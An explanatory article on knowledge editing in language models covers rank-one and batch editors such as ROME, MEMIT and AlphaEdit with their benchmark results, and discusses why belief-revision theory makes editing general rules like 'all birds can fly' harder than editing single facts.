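# Why editing one fact in a language model is easier than editing a general rule

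## How a single fact is edited in a language model

Knowledge editing means changing a chosen part of what a trained language model outputs without retraining it from scratch. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its output about the world depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and these go out of date. A model from 2019 may still output Theresa May's name when asked for the British prime minister. Training a replacement is expensive. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) reports that Meta's LLaMA model took 21 days to train on 2,048 processors and cost more than $2.4 million.

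Researchers have built editors, programs that change one fact in a language model by altering a small part of the network or adding a separate component to it. Editors work well on facts such as which club a footballer plays for. They do much worse on general statements such as "all birds can fly", partly because of how they work.

Most editing methods represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. The running example is a model whose training text stops in 2022, when Lionel Messi played for Paris Saint-Germain (PSG). The edit must replace (Messi, plays for, PSG) with (Messi, plays for, Inter Miami).

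### The feed-forward block as a memory

The editing methods described here work on transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights that much of the early work used, has 48 layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward block, and adds the output of both to each vector. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward block works on each token separately. In the feed-forward block, a first weight matrix and a simple non-linear function produce an intermediate vector k, and a second weight matrix W turns k into an output v = Wk.

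In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) edit facts by treating that second matrix, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. This builds on an observation by Mor Geva and colleagues. The key k represents the subject as it occurs in the text, and the value v holds the information the model retrieves about that subject, for instance that Messi is a footballer and plays for PSG. On Meng and colleagues' account, attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

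The key contains the subject but not the relation, so the relation has to go into the value. In a model that works from left to right, the vector at "Messi" in "Messi plays for" cannot reflect "plays for", because those words come later. Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, stress this point in contrasting such models with diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides.

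Meng and colleagues supported their reading with an experiment called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements it could complete correctly, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's name, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In a third set of runs, they kept the noise but restored internal vectors from the clean run, one at a time. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward blocks accounted for 6.6 points of recovery at their peak, compared with 1.6 for attention.

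A successful edit in a layer is poor evidence that the old fact was stored there. The editor uses the same layer for every fact, a default that comes from averaged tracing results, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) describes. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, cite that paper for the finding that depth makes little difference to whether an edit succeeds.

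### ROME step by step

Meng and colleagues based Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) on this view. ROME changes only the matrix W in one feed-forward block.

The first step is to choose which layer to edit. For GPT-2 XL this is layer 18, near the centre of the layers where tracing showed a feed-forward effect. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, the default is layer 6.

The second step is to compute the subject's key, k*. The editor runs the model on short texts that have random openings and end in "Messi", records the intermediate vector at the last token of the name, and averages these vectors. Averaging makes the key less sensitive to the text before the name. Without the random openings, ROME's overall score on its paper's own benchmark fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

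Finding the value v* takes more work because nobody can write down the vector that means "plays for Inter Miami", so the editor has to search for it. With all weights frozen, the editor replaces the block's output at "Messi" with a trial vector and adjusts that vector, over at most 20 steps, until the model gives "Inter Miami" a high probability after "Messi plays for". A second term in the objective penalises changes in how the model continues "Messi is a", so that the model still describes him as a footballer. This safeguard doesn't always work. After an edit that credited the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL generated text saying that the company had used the game "as a standard for Microsoft Office".

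The last step writes the pair into W in a single calculation. In the notation of He and colleagues:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value W currently returns, and the denominator is a scalar. Λ is therefore a column vector, and multiplying it by a row vector gives a rank-one matrix, hence the method's name.

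C summarises the keys that occur at the layer in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys, collected at every token of randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. For each pair of positions in the key vector, C records how strongly the two entries tend to be large together across the sample. This is the uncentred covariance, C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the sampled keys. C is large in directions that many keys share, so multiplying k* by C⁻¹ reduces its components in those directions and keeps what is distinctive about the key for Messi.

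One line of algebra shows that the new matrix returns the new value:

W′k* = Wk* + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*

The number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* cancels the denominator of Λ, so the edited matrix sends k* to v*. Many other matrices would also do this, but this one has the smallest squared error on the sampled keys and their old values, which is why the formula includes C.

The same algebra gives the effect on any other key k. Its output moves by some fraction s of the same gap:

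W′k = Wk + s(v* − Wk*), where s = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*

Suppose, for example, that keys have two entries, W and C are both the identity matrix, k* = (1, 0) and v* = (3, 1). The gap is then (2, 1). For the key (0, 1), the fraction s is zero, so the output does not change. For (0.8, 0.2), s is 0.8, so the output moves from (0.8, 0.2) to (2.4, 1). An edit therefore changes the block's output for a prompt only to the extent that the prompt's key resembles k*. This applies both to reworded questions, where the editor wants the change, and to questions about other footballers, where the editor does not.

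### Reliability, generalisation and locality

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) sets out three standards for a good edit, which later papers have kept under varying names. Reliability is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalisation is how often it still gives the new answer when that prompt is reworded. Locality, which some papers call specificity, is how far its answers to unrelated prompts stay unchanged.

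Messi's club was one of their own examples. They took a small question-answering model that replied "Barcelona B" to "What is Messi's club team?" and edited it to reply "PSG". For the later move to Inter Miami, the checks would run as follows:

- Reliability: the model completes "Messi plays for" with "Inter Miami".
- Generalisation: it also answers "Inter Miami" to "Which club is Messi with these days?"
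- Locality: it still places Neymar, Messi's team-mate in 2022, at PSG, and its answer to "Where in the US is Raleigh?" is the same as before.

The Neymar question is a much harder test than the Raleigh one, because similar subjects tend to have similar keys. Mitchell and colleagues drew their locality questions at random, which can miss errors about similar subjects. In one of their examples, after they corrected the name of Mexico's president, the model gave the same name for the vice president.

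To catch such spillover, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a benchmark of 21,919 false facts to insert. Its locality prompts concern neighbouring subjects that share the old object. An edit counts as successful if the new object becomes more probable than the old one. This criterion is lenient because a third answer may be more probable than either, and choosing at random between the two would score about 50%.

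On this benchmark, ROME scored 100.0% for reliability in GPT-2 XL, 96.4% for generalisation and 75.4% for locality. The unedited model scored 78.1% for locality, so the edits lowered it by only 2.7 points. Plain fine-tuning (further training on the new sentence, here changing only one layer) also scored 100.0% for reliability, but only 40.4% for locality.

Generalisation depends on which layer is edited. He et al. edited 100 CounterFact facts in GPT-J and found that generalisation fell from 99.5% with edits at layer 5 to 73.0% at layer 20, while reliability fell only from 100% to 94%. The average cosine similarity between the keys produced by the original and reworded prompts (1 means the same direction) also fell, from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. This fits the algebra above, since a less similar key should receive a smaller share of the edit, but a correlation across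 layers does not prove the cause.

None of the three measures tests whether the model also updates facts that follow from the edited one. If Messi plays for Inter Miami, his home games take place in the United States, and he no longer plays in the French league. A model could score full marks on reliability, generalisation and locality and still give Paris as the location of his home ground. Researchers later named these knock-on changes ripple effects and built separate tests for them.

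In early work, Meng and colleagues also looked at an edit's consequences by having the edited models write freely and scoring the text by its word overlap with reference articles. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, for example, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond. But word overlap doesn't measure how many of the consequences a model gets right. They also acknowledged that an edit works in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two edits.

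### Other editors from 2021 to 2023

ROME was one of several designs from these years, and the others change different things.

MEND, the editor that Mitchell and colleagues introduced with their three standards, came before ROME. It starts from the gradient, which ordinary fine-tuning would use to update the weights. Because that update overfits when it comes from a single example, MEND trains small auxiliary networks to turn the gradient into a better one. The gradient of a weight matrix is very large, but for one token of one example it is the outer product of two vectors, the error signal at the layer's output and the layer's input, so the auxiliary networks only need to transform those vectors. They are trained on many sample edits, each paired with a reworded question and an unrelated one. The training objective rewards the right answer to the reworded question and penalises any change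 in the model's output on the unrelated one. MEND is therefore trained for generalisation and locality, whereas ROME gets them from the geometry of the keys. In GPT-J, MEND succeeded on 88% of edit prompts and rewordings, against 80% for fine-tuning.

MEMIT extends ROME to many edits at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, put the new keys side by side in a matrix K₁ and the corresponding gaps in a matrix R, and compute one update for the whole batch:

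Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

In MEMIT, C₀ is ROME's C multiplied by a constant that sets how much the old associations count. ROME requires an exact match for its one new fact, while MEMIT minimises the total squared error over new and old associations together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between the two objectives. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), each taking a roughly equal share. After 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on reliability, 88.6% on generalisation and 73.7% on locality. ROME, which had to make the edits one after another, scored about 50% on all three, no better than chance, and had begun to decline by 32 edits.

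GRACE adds a lookup table to one layer and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Each entry holds a key (the vector that reached the layer when the model made its mistake), a value that produces the corrected answer, and a radius. When a new input arrives, the system finds the nearest stored key. If the input falls within that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output; otherwise the original model runs unchanged. If a new edit lands near an old one with the same answer, GRACE widens the old radius; if the answers differ, it shrinks the old radius and adds a second entry. Hartvigsen and colleagues made 1,000 successive corrections to a small question-answering model with 137 entries, and the model kept an accuracy score of 0.96 on the corrected questions. Its score on its original test data fell from 0.72 to 0.69.

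In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The user writes, for example, "Messi now plays for Inter Miami" and puts the question after it. Every prompt has to include the statement, because without it the model behaves exactly as it did before.

### The editors in use now

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a later descendant of ROME and MEMIT that is now the method recent papers most often try to beat. It addresses the damage that builds up when one model receives many edits in succession. The method takes a large sample of keys K₀ for knowledge that should stay unchanged and constructs a projection matrix P such that PK₀ = 0. It then adds ΔP, instead of the original update Δ, to the weight matrix W. Because (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, the sampled keys keep their old values however large the update is. In practice the guarantee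 is approximate, because real keys leave almost no directions completely unused and AlphaEdit treats the directions they barely use as free.

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit with 2,000 successive CounterFact edits to Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated that run in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and continued to 10,000 edits. The first four rows below come from the original paper and the last three from the repeat. All figures are percentages.

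| Llama 3 on CounterFact | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME, 2,000 edits | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT, 2,000 edits | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit, 2,000 edits | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| AlphaEdit repeated, 2,000 edits | 99.3 | 93.4 | 69.0 |
| AlphaEdit repeated, 5,000 edits | 49.0 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| AlphaEdit repeated, 10,000 edits | 69.4 | 60.8 | 52.9 |

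The original result holds up, within limits. Scores fall to chance by 5,000 edits and partly recover at 10,000, but there is no agreed explanation for the recovery. AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, whose layers differ in design from those of the models it was written for. Suresh and Hariharan also found that the edited models often generated incoherent text even when their probability scores were excellent. They could not tell whether the editor or a fault in the published code caused this.

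MEMIT and AlphaEdit are among the editors usually used for comparison in papers from the second half of 2026. *ALOE* (2026) lists ROME, MEMIT, MEND, GRACE and AlphaEdit as "five established knowledge editors" and finds AlphaEdit the strongest of them overall. *MuEdit* (2026) uses fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PRUNE and AnyEdit as comparisons. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) both include MEMIT, AlphaEdit and WISE, which stores new facts in a side memory separate from the original weights.

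The ranking of these editing methods changes with the paper and the number of edits. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit beats ROME and MEMIT for single edits in GPT-J (89.1% against 83.7% for both). But on a combined score over 2,000 facts, it reports 0.80 for ROME and 0.46 for AlphaEdit, the reverse of what Fang and colleagues found. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), ROME's reliability falls from about 0.8 after one edit to 0.06 or less after 50, while AlphaEdit's is still about 0.8 after 100. These conflicting results make scores from different papers hard to compare. ROME is still used for editing one fact at a time, and Guo and colleagues based their own editor on it.

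## What should change when a general rule changes

If we edit a model to say that Messi plays for Inter Miami, someone who follows football could list most of the ripple effects in a few minutes. A rule, a general statement that covers many cases, can have thousands of consequences, and people may disagree about some of them. To judge whether an editing method has changed a rule properly, we first have to decide what a proper change would be. Philosophers and computer scientists were working on that question well before language models existed.

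### Three edits to "all birds can fly"

Suppose someone believes the false rule that all birds can fly. She also believes that sparrows and penguins are birds, that bats are flying mammals, and that wings are for flying. If she is consistent, she believes that penguins can fly too. "Changing the rule" could mean replacing it with its opposite, adding an exception, or weakening "all" to "normally". The table shows what she should believe after each edit.

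| | "No bird can fly" | "All birds except penguins can fly" | "Birds normally fly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sparrow | Cannot fly | Can fly | Presumably flies |
| A penguin | Cannot fly | Cannot fly | Presumably flies, unless she knows that penguins don't |
| An unnamed bird | Cannot fly | Can fly, if it isn't a penguin | Presumably flies, until she learns more about it |
| A bat | Can fly | Can fly | Can fly |
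| What wings are for | Flight in bats, unclear in birds | Flight, except in penguins | Usually flight |

If someone comes to believe that no bird can fly, she can deduce that sparrows, penguins and all other birds can't fly. But she can't deduce from this what birds' wings are for, which might be swimming, balance, display or nothing at all. She also has to explain every sparrow she has seen in the air. She could even keep believing that sparrows fly by deciding that they aren't birds.

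The opposite of "All birds can fly" is "No birds can fly," which is a much stronger claim than the plain denial, "Not all birds can fly." The denial requires only one flightless bird, so someone who accepts it can keep almost everything they believed about sparrows. People use "the opposite" loosely for both, so anyone requesting an edit has to make clear which one they mean.

Adding the penguin exception changes few answers, but deciding whether an unnamed bird flies now takes some judgement. A bird in a London park almost certainly flies, while one on an Antarctic beach may well not.

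Weakening the rule to "birds normally fly" changes hardly any answers until more information arrives. If she learns that the unnamed bird is an emu, and that emus don't fly, she can withdraw her conclusion about that bird and keep the rule. The same information would contradict the rule "all birds can fly". A test consisting only of questions about whether birds fly would therefore miss this edit. To detect it, a tester would have to ask about a bird, supply a further fact, and ask again.

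The model's answers about bats should stay the same. This is a hard test of locality because bats, like birds, have wings and fly, and may have similar keys. Sparrows present the opposite problem. If their key differs much from the one for "birds", a ROME edit to the rule will barely change the model's answers about sparrows, even where the new rule logically applies to them.

The number of beliefs that change depends heavily on the edit. "No bird can fly" reverses the answer for all of the roughly 11,000 living bird species. It also has ripple effects for each species, such as how it hunts and how it escapes from cats. Even five of these per species would add 55,000 changes. The penguin exception affects fewer than twenty species, so it is closer in size to the Messi edit. "Birds normally fly" reverses no answer about a typical species, but it means that any of those answers could later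 be withdrawn.

### Giving up as little as possible

The best-known theory of how to revise beliefs is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, AGM represents what someone believes as a set K of sentences that includes all of its logical consequences. The believer in this theory is idealized, since no person draws every conclusion that follows from their beliefs.

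AGM has three operations. Expansion, K + p, adds a sentence p and removes nothing. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever contradicts it. Contraction removes a belief without asserting its negation, a distinction that *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) draws on in its study of how language models respond when evidence is withdrawn. Someone who contracts by "all birds can fly" has no view on whether all birds can fly, while someone who revises by "no bird can fly" has a firm one. The standard definition builds revision from the other two operations, where ¬p means "not p":

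K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The believer first removes the denial of the new sentence, and then adds the sentence. She should follow the principle of minimal change, which is to give up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible.

Suppose someone believes that all birds can fly and that Tweety is a bird, then learns that Tweety cannot fly. They have to give up one of the first two beliefs. The principle of minimal change doesn't determine which, since either choice removes a single belief. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how "entrenched" they are and giving up those with the least explanatory power first. This generally favours natural laws over single facts, so applied mechanically it would lead them to keep the rule and conclude that Tweety isn't a bird. But if they could see that Tweety was a penguin, they would give up the rule instead. The AGM theory of belief revision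 defines which revisions are permissible, but it doesn't supply the ranking.

Someone who accepts "no bird can fly" must stop believing "some bird can fly", which she has thousands of separate grounds for believing. She believes that sparrows are birds and that sparrows fly, that robins are birds and that robins fly, and so on. Each pair of beliefs implies that some bird can fly, so she has to give up at least one belief from every pair. Even the smallest consistent change therefore removes thousands of beliefs.

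How a person should revise their beliefs depends partly on why they held them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Abe and Bob, who both expect the Liberal Party to support a steel subsidy and Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, to vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob no longer does. Neither has made a mistake, even though they started with the same two expectations.

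Someone who stops believing that all birds can fly still has reason to believe that sparrows can if she has watched them fly, but not if she only inferred it from the rule. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, lists among the criticisms of AGM that it treats derived and independent beliefs alike. A language model's training text contains plenty about both birds in general and sparrows, and we can't tell from its answers alone which of the two a given answer depends on. The correct answers after an edit could therefore differ between two models that gave identical answers before it, and a benchmark with a single answer key would mark one of them wrong.

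In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) borrow a related picture from the philosophers W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian, who described a person's beliefs as a web. Beliefs near the middle are harder to overturn than those at the edge, though a person can eventually give up any of them. "Tweety can fly" is near the edge, and "all birds can fly" is further in because more beliefs depend on it. When something surprises people, they usually revise beliefs near the edge. An editing method that rewrites a rule has to change a belief closer to the middle, then update the beliefs that depend on it.

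### Rules that tolerate exceptions

In classical logic, a single flightless bird refutes "all birds can fly". But people who meet a penguin don't usually stop expecting other birds to fly, because most everyday rules are defeasible, meaning that one can draw a conclusion from them and later withdraw it. *Defeasibility* (2023) gives the example of a strict axiom that every bird flies, which fails when Tweety turns out to be an emu.

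Classical logic can't represent this kind of withdrawal because it is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Non-monotonic logics drop that property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives an example with three premises: penguins are birds, birds usually fly, and penguins usually don't fly. These lead to opposite conclusions about whether a penguin flies. The specificity principle favours the default about the narrower category, so the conclusion is that the penguin doesn't fly. Adding an exception is easy on this approach because it only takes a new default about penguins, and the default about birds stays as it was.

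A harder question is how much else the exception should affect. If birds usually have wings, should we still infer that a bird that doesn't fly has them? A very cautious reasoner might treat penguins as odd birds and decline to infer any typical bird trait, which logicians call the drowning problem. One suggestion, which the encyclopedia credits to Robert Koons, is to look at causes and treat a flightless bird as an exception only for traits connected with flight, such as strong forelimb muscles. That example is awkward because penguins swim with powerful flippers, and it shows that getting a single exception right can require a lot of biology.

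Mammals normally don't fly but bats do, so bats are the opposite kind of exception from penguins. *Non-Monotonic Logic*, a separate article on Encyclopedia.com, uses bats to explain circumscription, a method that assumes as few exceptions as the evidence allows. Without any information about bats, one concludes that they don't fly, like other mammals. Adding that bats are exceptional changes that conclusion. This reasoning doesn't involve the rule about birds, so the bat row of the table stays constant.

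The wording of a rule also matters. "Birds fly" is a generic, a general statement without a word like "all" or "most" to specify how many cases it covers. Whether people accept a generic doesn't depend only on how many cases fit it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*, people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about 1% of ticks do, and reject "humans are right-handed" although more than 90% are. They accept "ducks lay eggs" but reject "ducks are female", even though only female ducks lay eggs. Adding "usually" can make a false generic true, as in "books are usually paperbacks".

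Linguists have not agreed on what generics, such as "birds fly", mean. *Genericity* (Cohen, 2022) divides the theories into two broad groups. One, the inductivist view, holds that a generic is true when enough individuals have the property, which leaves open how many is enough. This is a practical difficulty for an editor because "all birds can fly", "most birds can fly" and "birds fly" have different consequences, and ordinary writing probably contains the generic far more often than the version with "all". Someone who edits the sentence with "all" may be changing a statement the model never relied on.

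### When nobody knows the right answer

Hase and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and a philosopher at the University of North Carolina, argue that model editing inherits all these difficulties and that research on it has not addressed them. Their preprint lists 12 open problems, and the journal version lists 13. They use a Bayesian standard of comparison, in which beliefs come in degrees and new evidence should shift those degrees according to the rules of probability. Several of the open problems are especially severe for rules.

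How much a general rule should change depends partly on background beliefs, which Hase and colleagues explain with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green apple is a non-black non-raven, so seeing one should count as evidence that all ravens are black, which seems absurd. The usual Bayesian answer is that it does count, by an amount that depends on how many objects one thinks are still unseen. If every raven so far has been black and only one object in the world remains unseen, learning that it's a green apple proves the rule. If billions remain, seeing the apple provides almost no evidence. Two people can therefore see the same thing and rationally draw different conclusions about the rule. The same problem arises when inserting "Tweety cannot fly" into a model, because the proper effect on "birds fly" depends on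 what the model already represents about birds and about Tweety. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier editing work that had checked a model's background beliefs.

Another difficulty is that an edit may be compatible with many possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the world most similar to the actual one. The AGM theory of belief revision has an equivalent version, in which the believer moves to the closest worlds where the new sentence is true. Both need a measure of similarity, and often none is obvious. Hase and colleagues point out that the difficulty tends to arise whenever an edit has the form "it is not the case that X". "Not all birds can fly" has that form, and it doesn't specify which birds are the exceptions.

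With drastic edits, people can't even list the ways other facts might change. If the moon were made of cheese, it's unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and NASA passed it off as rock. Hase and colleagues think such edits are worth testing because changing a core belief is the hardest test of an editing method, but nobody can write a full set of correct answers to score the results against. "No bird can fly" is a less extreme edit, though it would still require a different history of evolution.

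The correct answers after milder edits are hard to label. Suppose a model learns only that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate. What probability should it then give to the species being venomous? Most people don't know, experts may disagree, and people are bad at estimating probabilities. If half the annotators say "very likely" and half say "very unlikely", averaging doesn't help, because it gives an answer that none of them believes. A test for "birds normally fly" would need such a probability for the unnamed bird.

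Hase and colleagues also doubt that a model contains anything an editor could use to trigger a rational update. They question why a few training steps that make "Cowboy Carter" more likely after "Beyoncé's last studio album is" should lead the model to rationally update everything else about Beyoncé. Models learn to predict text from a fixed collection of documents, and later training on human feedback also uses a fixed set of judgements. Neither kind of training requires a model to take in a change in the world and work out what follows. As evidence on the other side, they mention that models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from sources that have proved reliable.

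Tests that put the new information in the prompt suggest that models learn to revise their conclusions to some extent. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), every model raised its confidence in a hypothesis on average after supporting evidence and lowered it after contrary evidence, though by very different amounts. *DeltaLogic* (2026) gives models a small logic problem, changes one premise, and repeats the question. On 30 such problems, Qwen3-1.7B got 66.7% right at first and 46.7% after the change. The larger Qwen3-4B got none right in one set of cases where the change removed a premise that supported the conclusion, while Phi-4-mini got 66.7%. These models are small and far weaker than the best available in 2026. Neither test changed the models' weights, so a model may have learned to revise conclusions while reading and still be unable to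 do so when an editor changes its weights.

### The case for not editing at all

Pinter and Elhadad (2023), in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, conclude that nobody should rely on editing to keep a model's facts correct. They first argue that a language model is a poor fact store. Developers train it to continue text plausibly, so if most people wrote that Los Angeles was the capital of California, the model ought to write that too. They also cite evidence that models answered related questions inconsistently and were worse than conventional reasoning software at working out which categories fall under which. That evidence dates from 2023 or earlier, and models now reason far better, so this part of the argument is somewhat weaker today.

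The title of Pinter and Elhadad's paper refers to their argument that there are too many facts to edit one at a time. Wikidata, a public database, held 107,323,022 notable items in October 2023, which they take as a rough count of the world's notable facts. This is probably a large underestimate, because one item can carry many facts. Facts also change daily, faster than editors can update them individually. If developers edit only the facts they consider important, their choices bias the model. Little-known facts are at particular risk because they seem to be easier to dislodge than popular ones, and testers are less likely to check them.

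Pinter and Elhadad's argument about consistency bears most directly on rules. They point to truth maintenance systems, programs that record which beliefs support which others. Updating such a system consistently can be NP-hard, meaning that no known fast method works in every case. They infer that editing a language model will at best produce a rough approximation and will probably miss rarely seen facts. But NP-hardness describes the worst case and applies equally to people and to retraining from scratch, and a good approximation may be enough.

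An editor that could change a rule together with all its instances would update thousands of facts at once. This would partly answer the objection about scale, but it would make the objection about consistency harder to answer, because the editor would have to keep many more facts consistent than an editor that changes a single fact about Messi.

Pinter and Elhadad would rather keep facts in an outside store that the model consults, and use editing only for jobs such as studying how models work. They admit that this alternative has faults, since GPT-3 often repeated outdated facts from its training even when given newer ones. Hase and colleagues reply that an outside store can conflict with what the model has learned, and that continued training is quite similar to editing. They think editing is still necessary because models will have to take in new facts over time and people need to be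 able to control what individual models treat as true. The need for editing doesn't show that consistent editing is feasible, and they deliberately leave how much computation Bayesian reasoning takes out of their critique.

### An experiment with an exact answer key

Nobody can write out every correct answer for the real world, so Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata and defined five dependencies between their properties. For example, where someone studied affects their likely occupation, and place of birth affects citizenship. They then generated a training text of 204 million tokens containing 100,000 facts. The text was deliberately noisy, with each fact appearing in ten simple sentences, at least six of which gave the correct answer. Other sentences used "and", "or" and "not", or stated that a claim was true or false.

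On this text they trained a transformer with 83 million weights from scratch, going through it about five times. It memorised more than 90% of the facts. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same text, mainly by counting how often each statement occurred. To find a person's likely occupation, the Bayesian model considers each possible school and weights it by its probability:

p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school)

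Suppose 80% of people from school A become architects and 10% of people from school B do. If Arthur went to A with probability 0.9 and to B with probability 0.1, his chance of being an architect is 0.72 + 0.01 = 0.73. If an edit raises the probability that he went to B to 0.95, his chance of being an architect should fall to 0.04 + 0.095 = 0.135. A consistent editor would have to make this second change even though the edit specifies only the first.

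Hase and colleagues made the edits with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. They applied a rank-1 version to the second matrix of the feed-forward block, the one that ROME changes, and trained it for 40 steps per edit. They describe the method as extremely similar to ROME, although it lacks ROME's extra term for preserving what kind of thing the subject is. The test set contained 5,000 cases, and the table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the Bayesian model.

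| Question | All edits, before | All edits, after | Dependent answer should change, before | Dependent answer should change, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| A possible dependent fact, same subject | 93 | 76 | 97 | 1 |
| Same relation, another subject | 92 | 91 | 91 | 90 |
| Another relation, another subject | 92 | 92 | 98 | 98 |

These edits look excellent by the usual measures, since the model always gets the edited fact right and its answers about other subjects barely change. But where the edit should also have changed a dependent fact, the model gave the new answer only 1% of the time. One edit moved Grace Stone Coates to San Salvador University, which in this artificial world made politician her most likely occupation instead of Hollywood producer, but the model's answer did not change to match.

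Accuracy was 76% across all edits, but half of the edits repeated what the training text already supported, and the two accuracy figures together imply that the dependent answer needed to change in at most about a quarter of cases. A benchmark that reported only the accuracy across all edits would therefore hide most of the failure.

The model was also inconsistent before anyone edited it. The probability it gave to a fact should have matched the probability it gave to "true" when judging the same fact as a claim. The two differed by 0.40 on average before the edits and by 0.52 after. So the model had memorised sentences containing "true" and "not" without learning what these words mean.

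Because the world is artificial, disputed labels and unknown training data can't explain the 1%. But the experiment is much weaker evidence about why the edits failed. The training text states people's occupations outright, so the model could have memorised them without learning that schools predict occupations. If it never learned that connection, no edit to a school could have carried over to an occupation. Only about 20% of the facts had a known dependency to learn from. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better, and that theirs lacked basic logical skills. They also tried only one editing method and one Bayesian model, which had the correct dependencies built in.

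The experiment tested whether a model applies an existing rule to a changed instance. The rule, "People from this school tend to become architects", works like a default, and it stayed the same while individual people moved between schools. Changing the rule itself would mean updating the occupation of everyone who attended the school, except those whose occupation the model had learned independently.

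*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports a related weakness in models trained on ordinary text, where edits fail when the prompt contains a negation. In one example, an edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The paper suggests that such edits may teach the model a shortcut for producing the new word without changing what it represents about the subject. This supports the finding about logical consistency using larger and more realistic models, but the paper doesn't repeat the comparison with exact Bayesian answers, which requires full knowledge of the training text.

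## Tests of whether an edited fact reaches its consequences

Hase and colleagues constructed the data their model was trained on, so they could score ripple effects exactly. For models trained on ordinary text, researchers use benchmarks. They edit one fact, ask the model about others that should follow from it, and take the correct answers from a public database such as Wikidata. The score is how often the edited model answers correctly, which many papers call portability.

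The edits in these benchmarks all change particular facts, such as who someone's sibling is. The researchers use general rules, such as "if A is B's sibling, then B is A's sibling," only to work out the right answers.

### Six kinds of question about one edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" and a benchmark for them, RippleEdits. In the paper's running example, an edit adds Nicholas Carminowe as a sibling of the musician Prince. The benchmark then tests the edited model with six kinds of question.

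| Criterion | Example question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince, since the relation holds in both directions |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | The list now includes Nicholas's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | The list now includes Nicholas, since Prince founded the label |
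| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | The list includes Nicholas, since this is Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have apart from Nicholas? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

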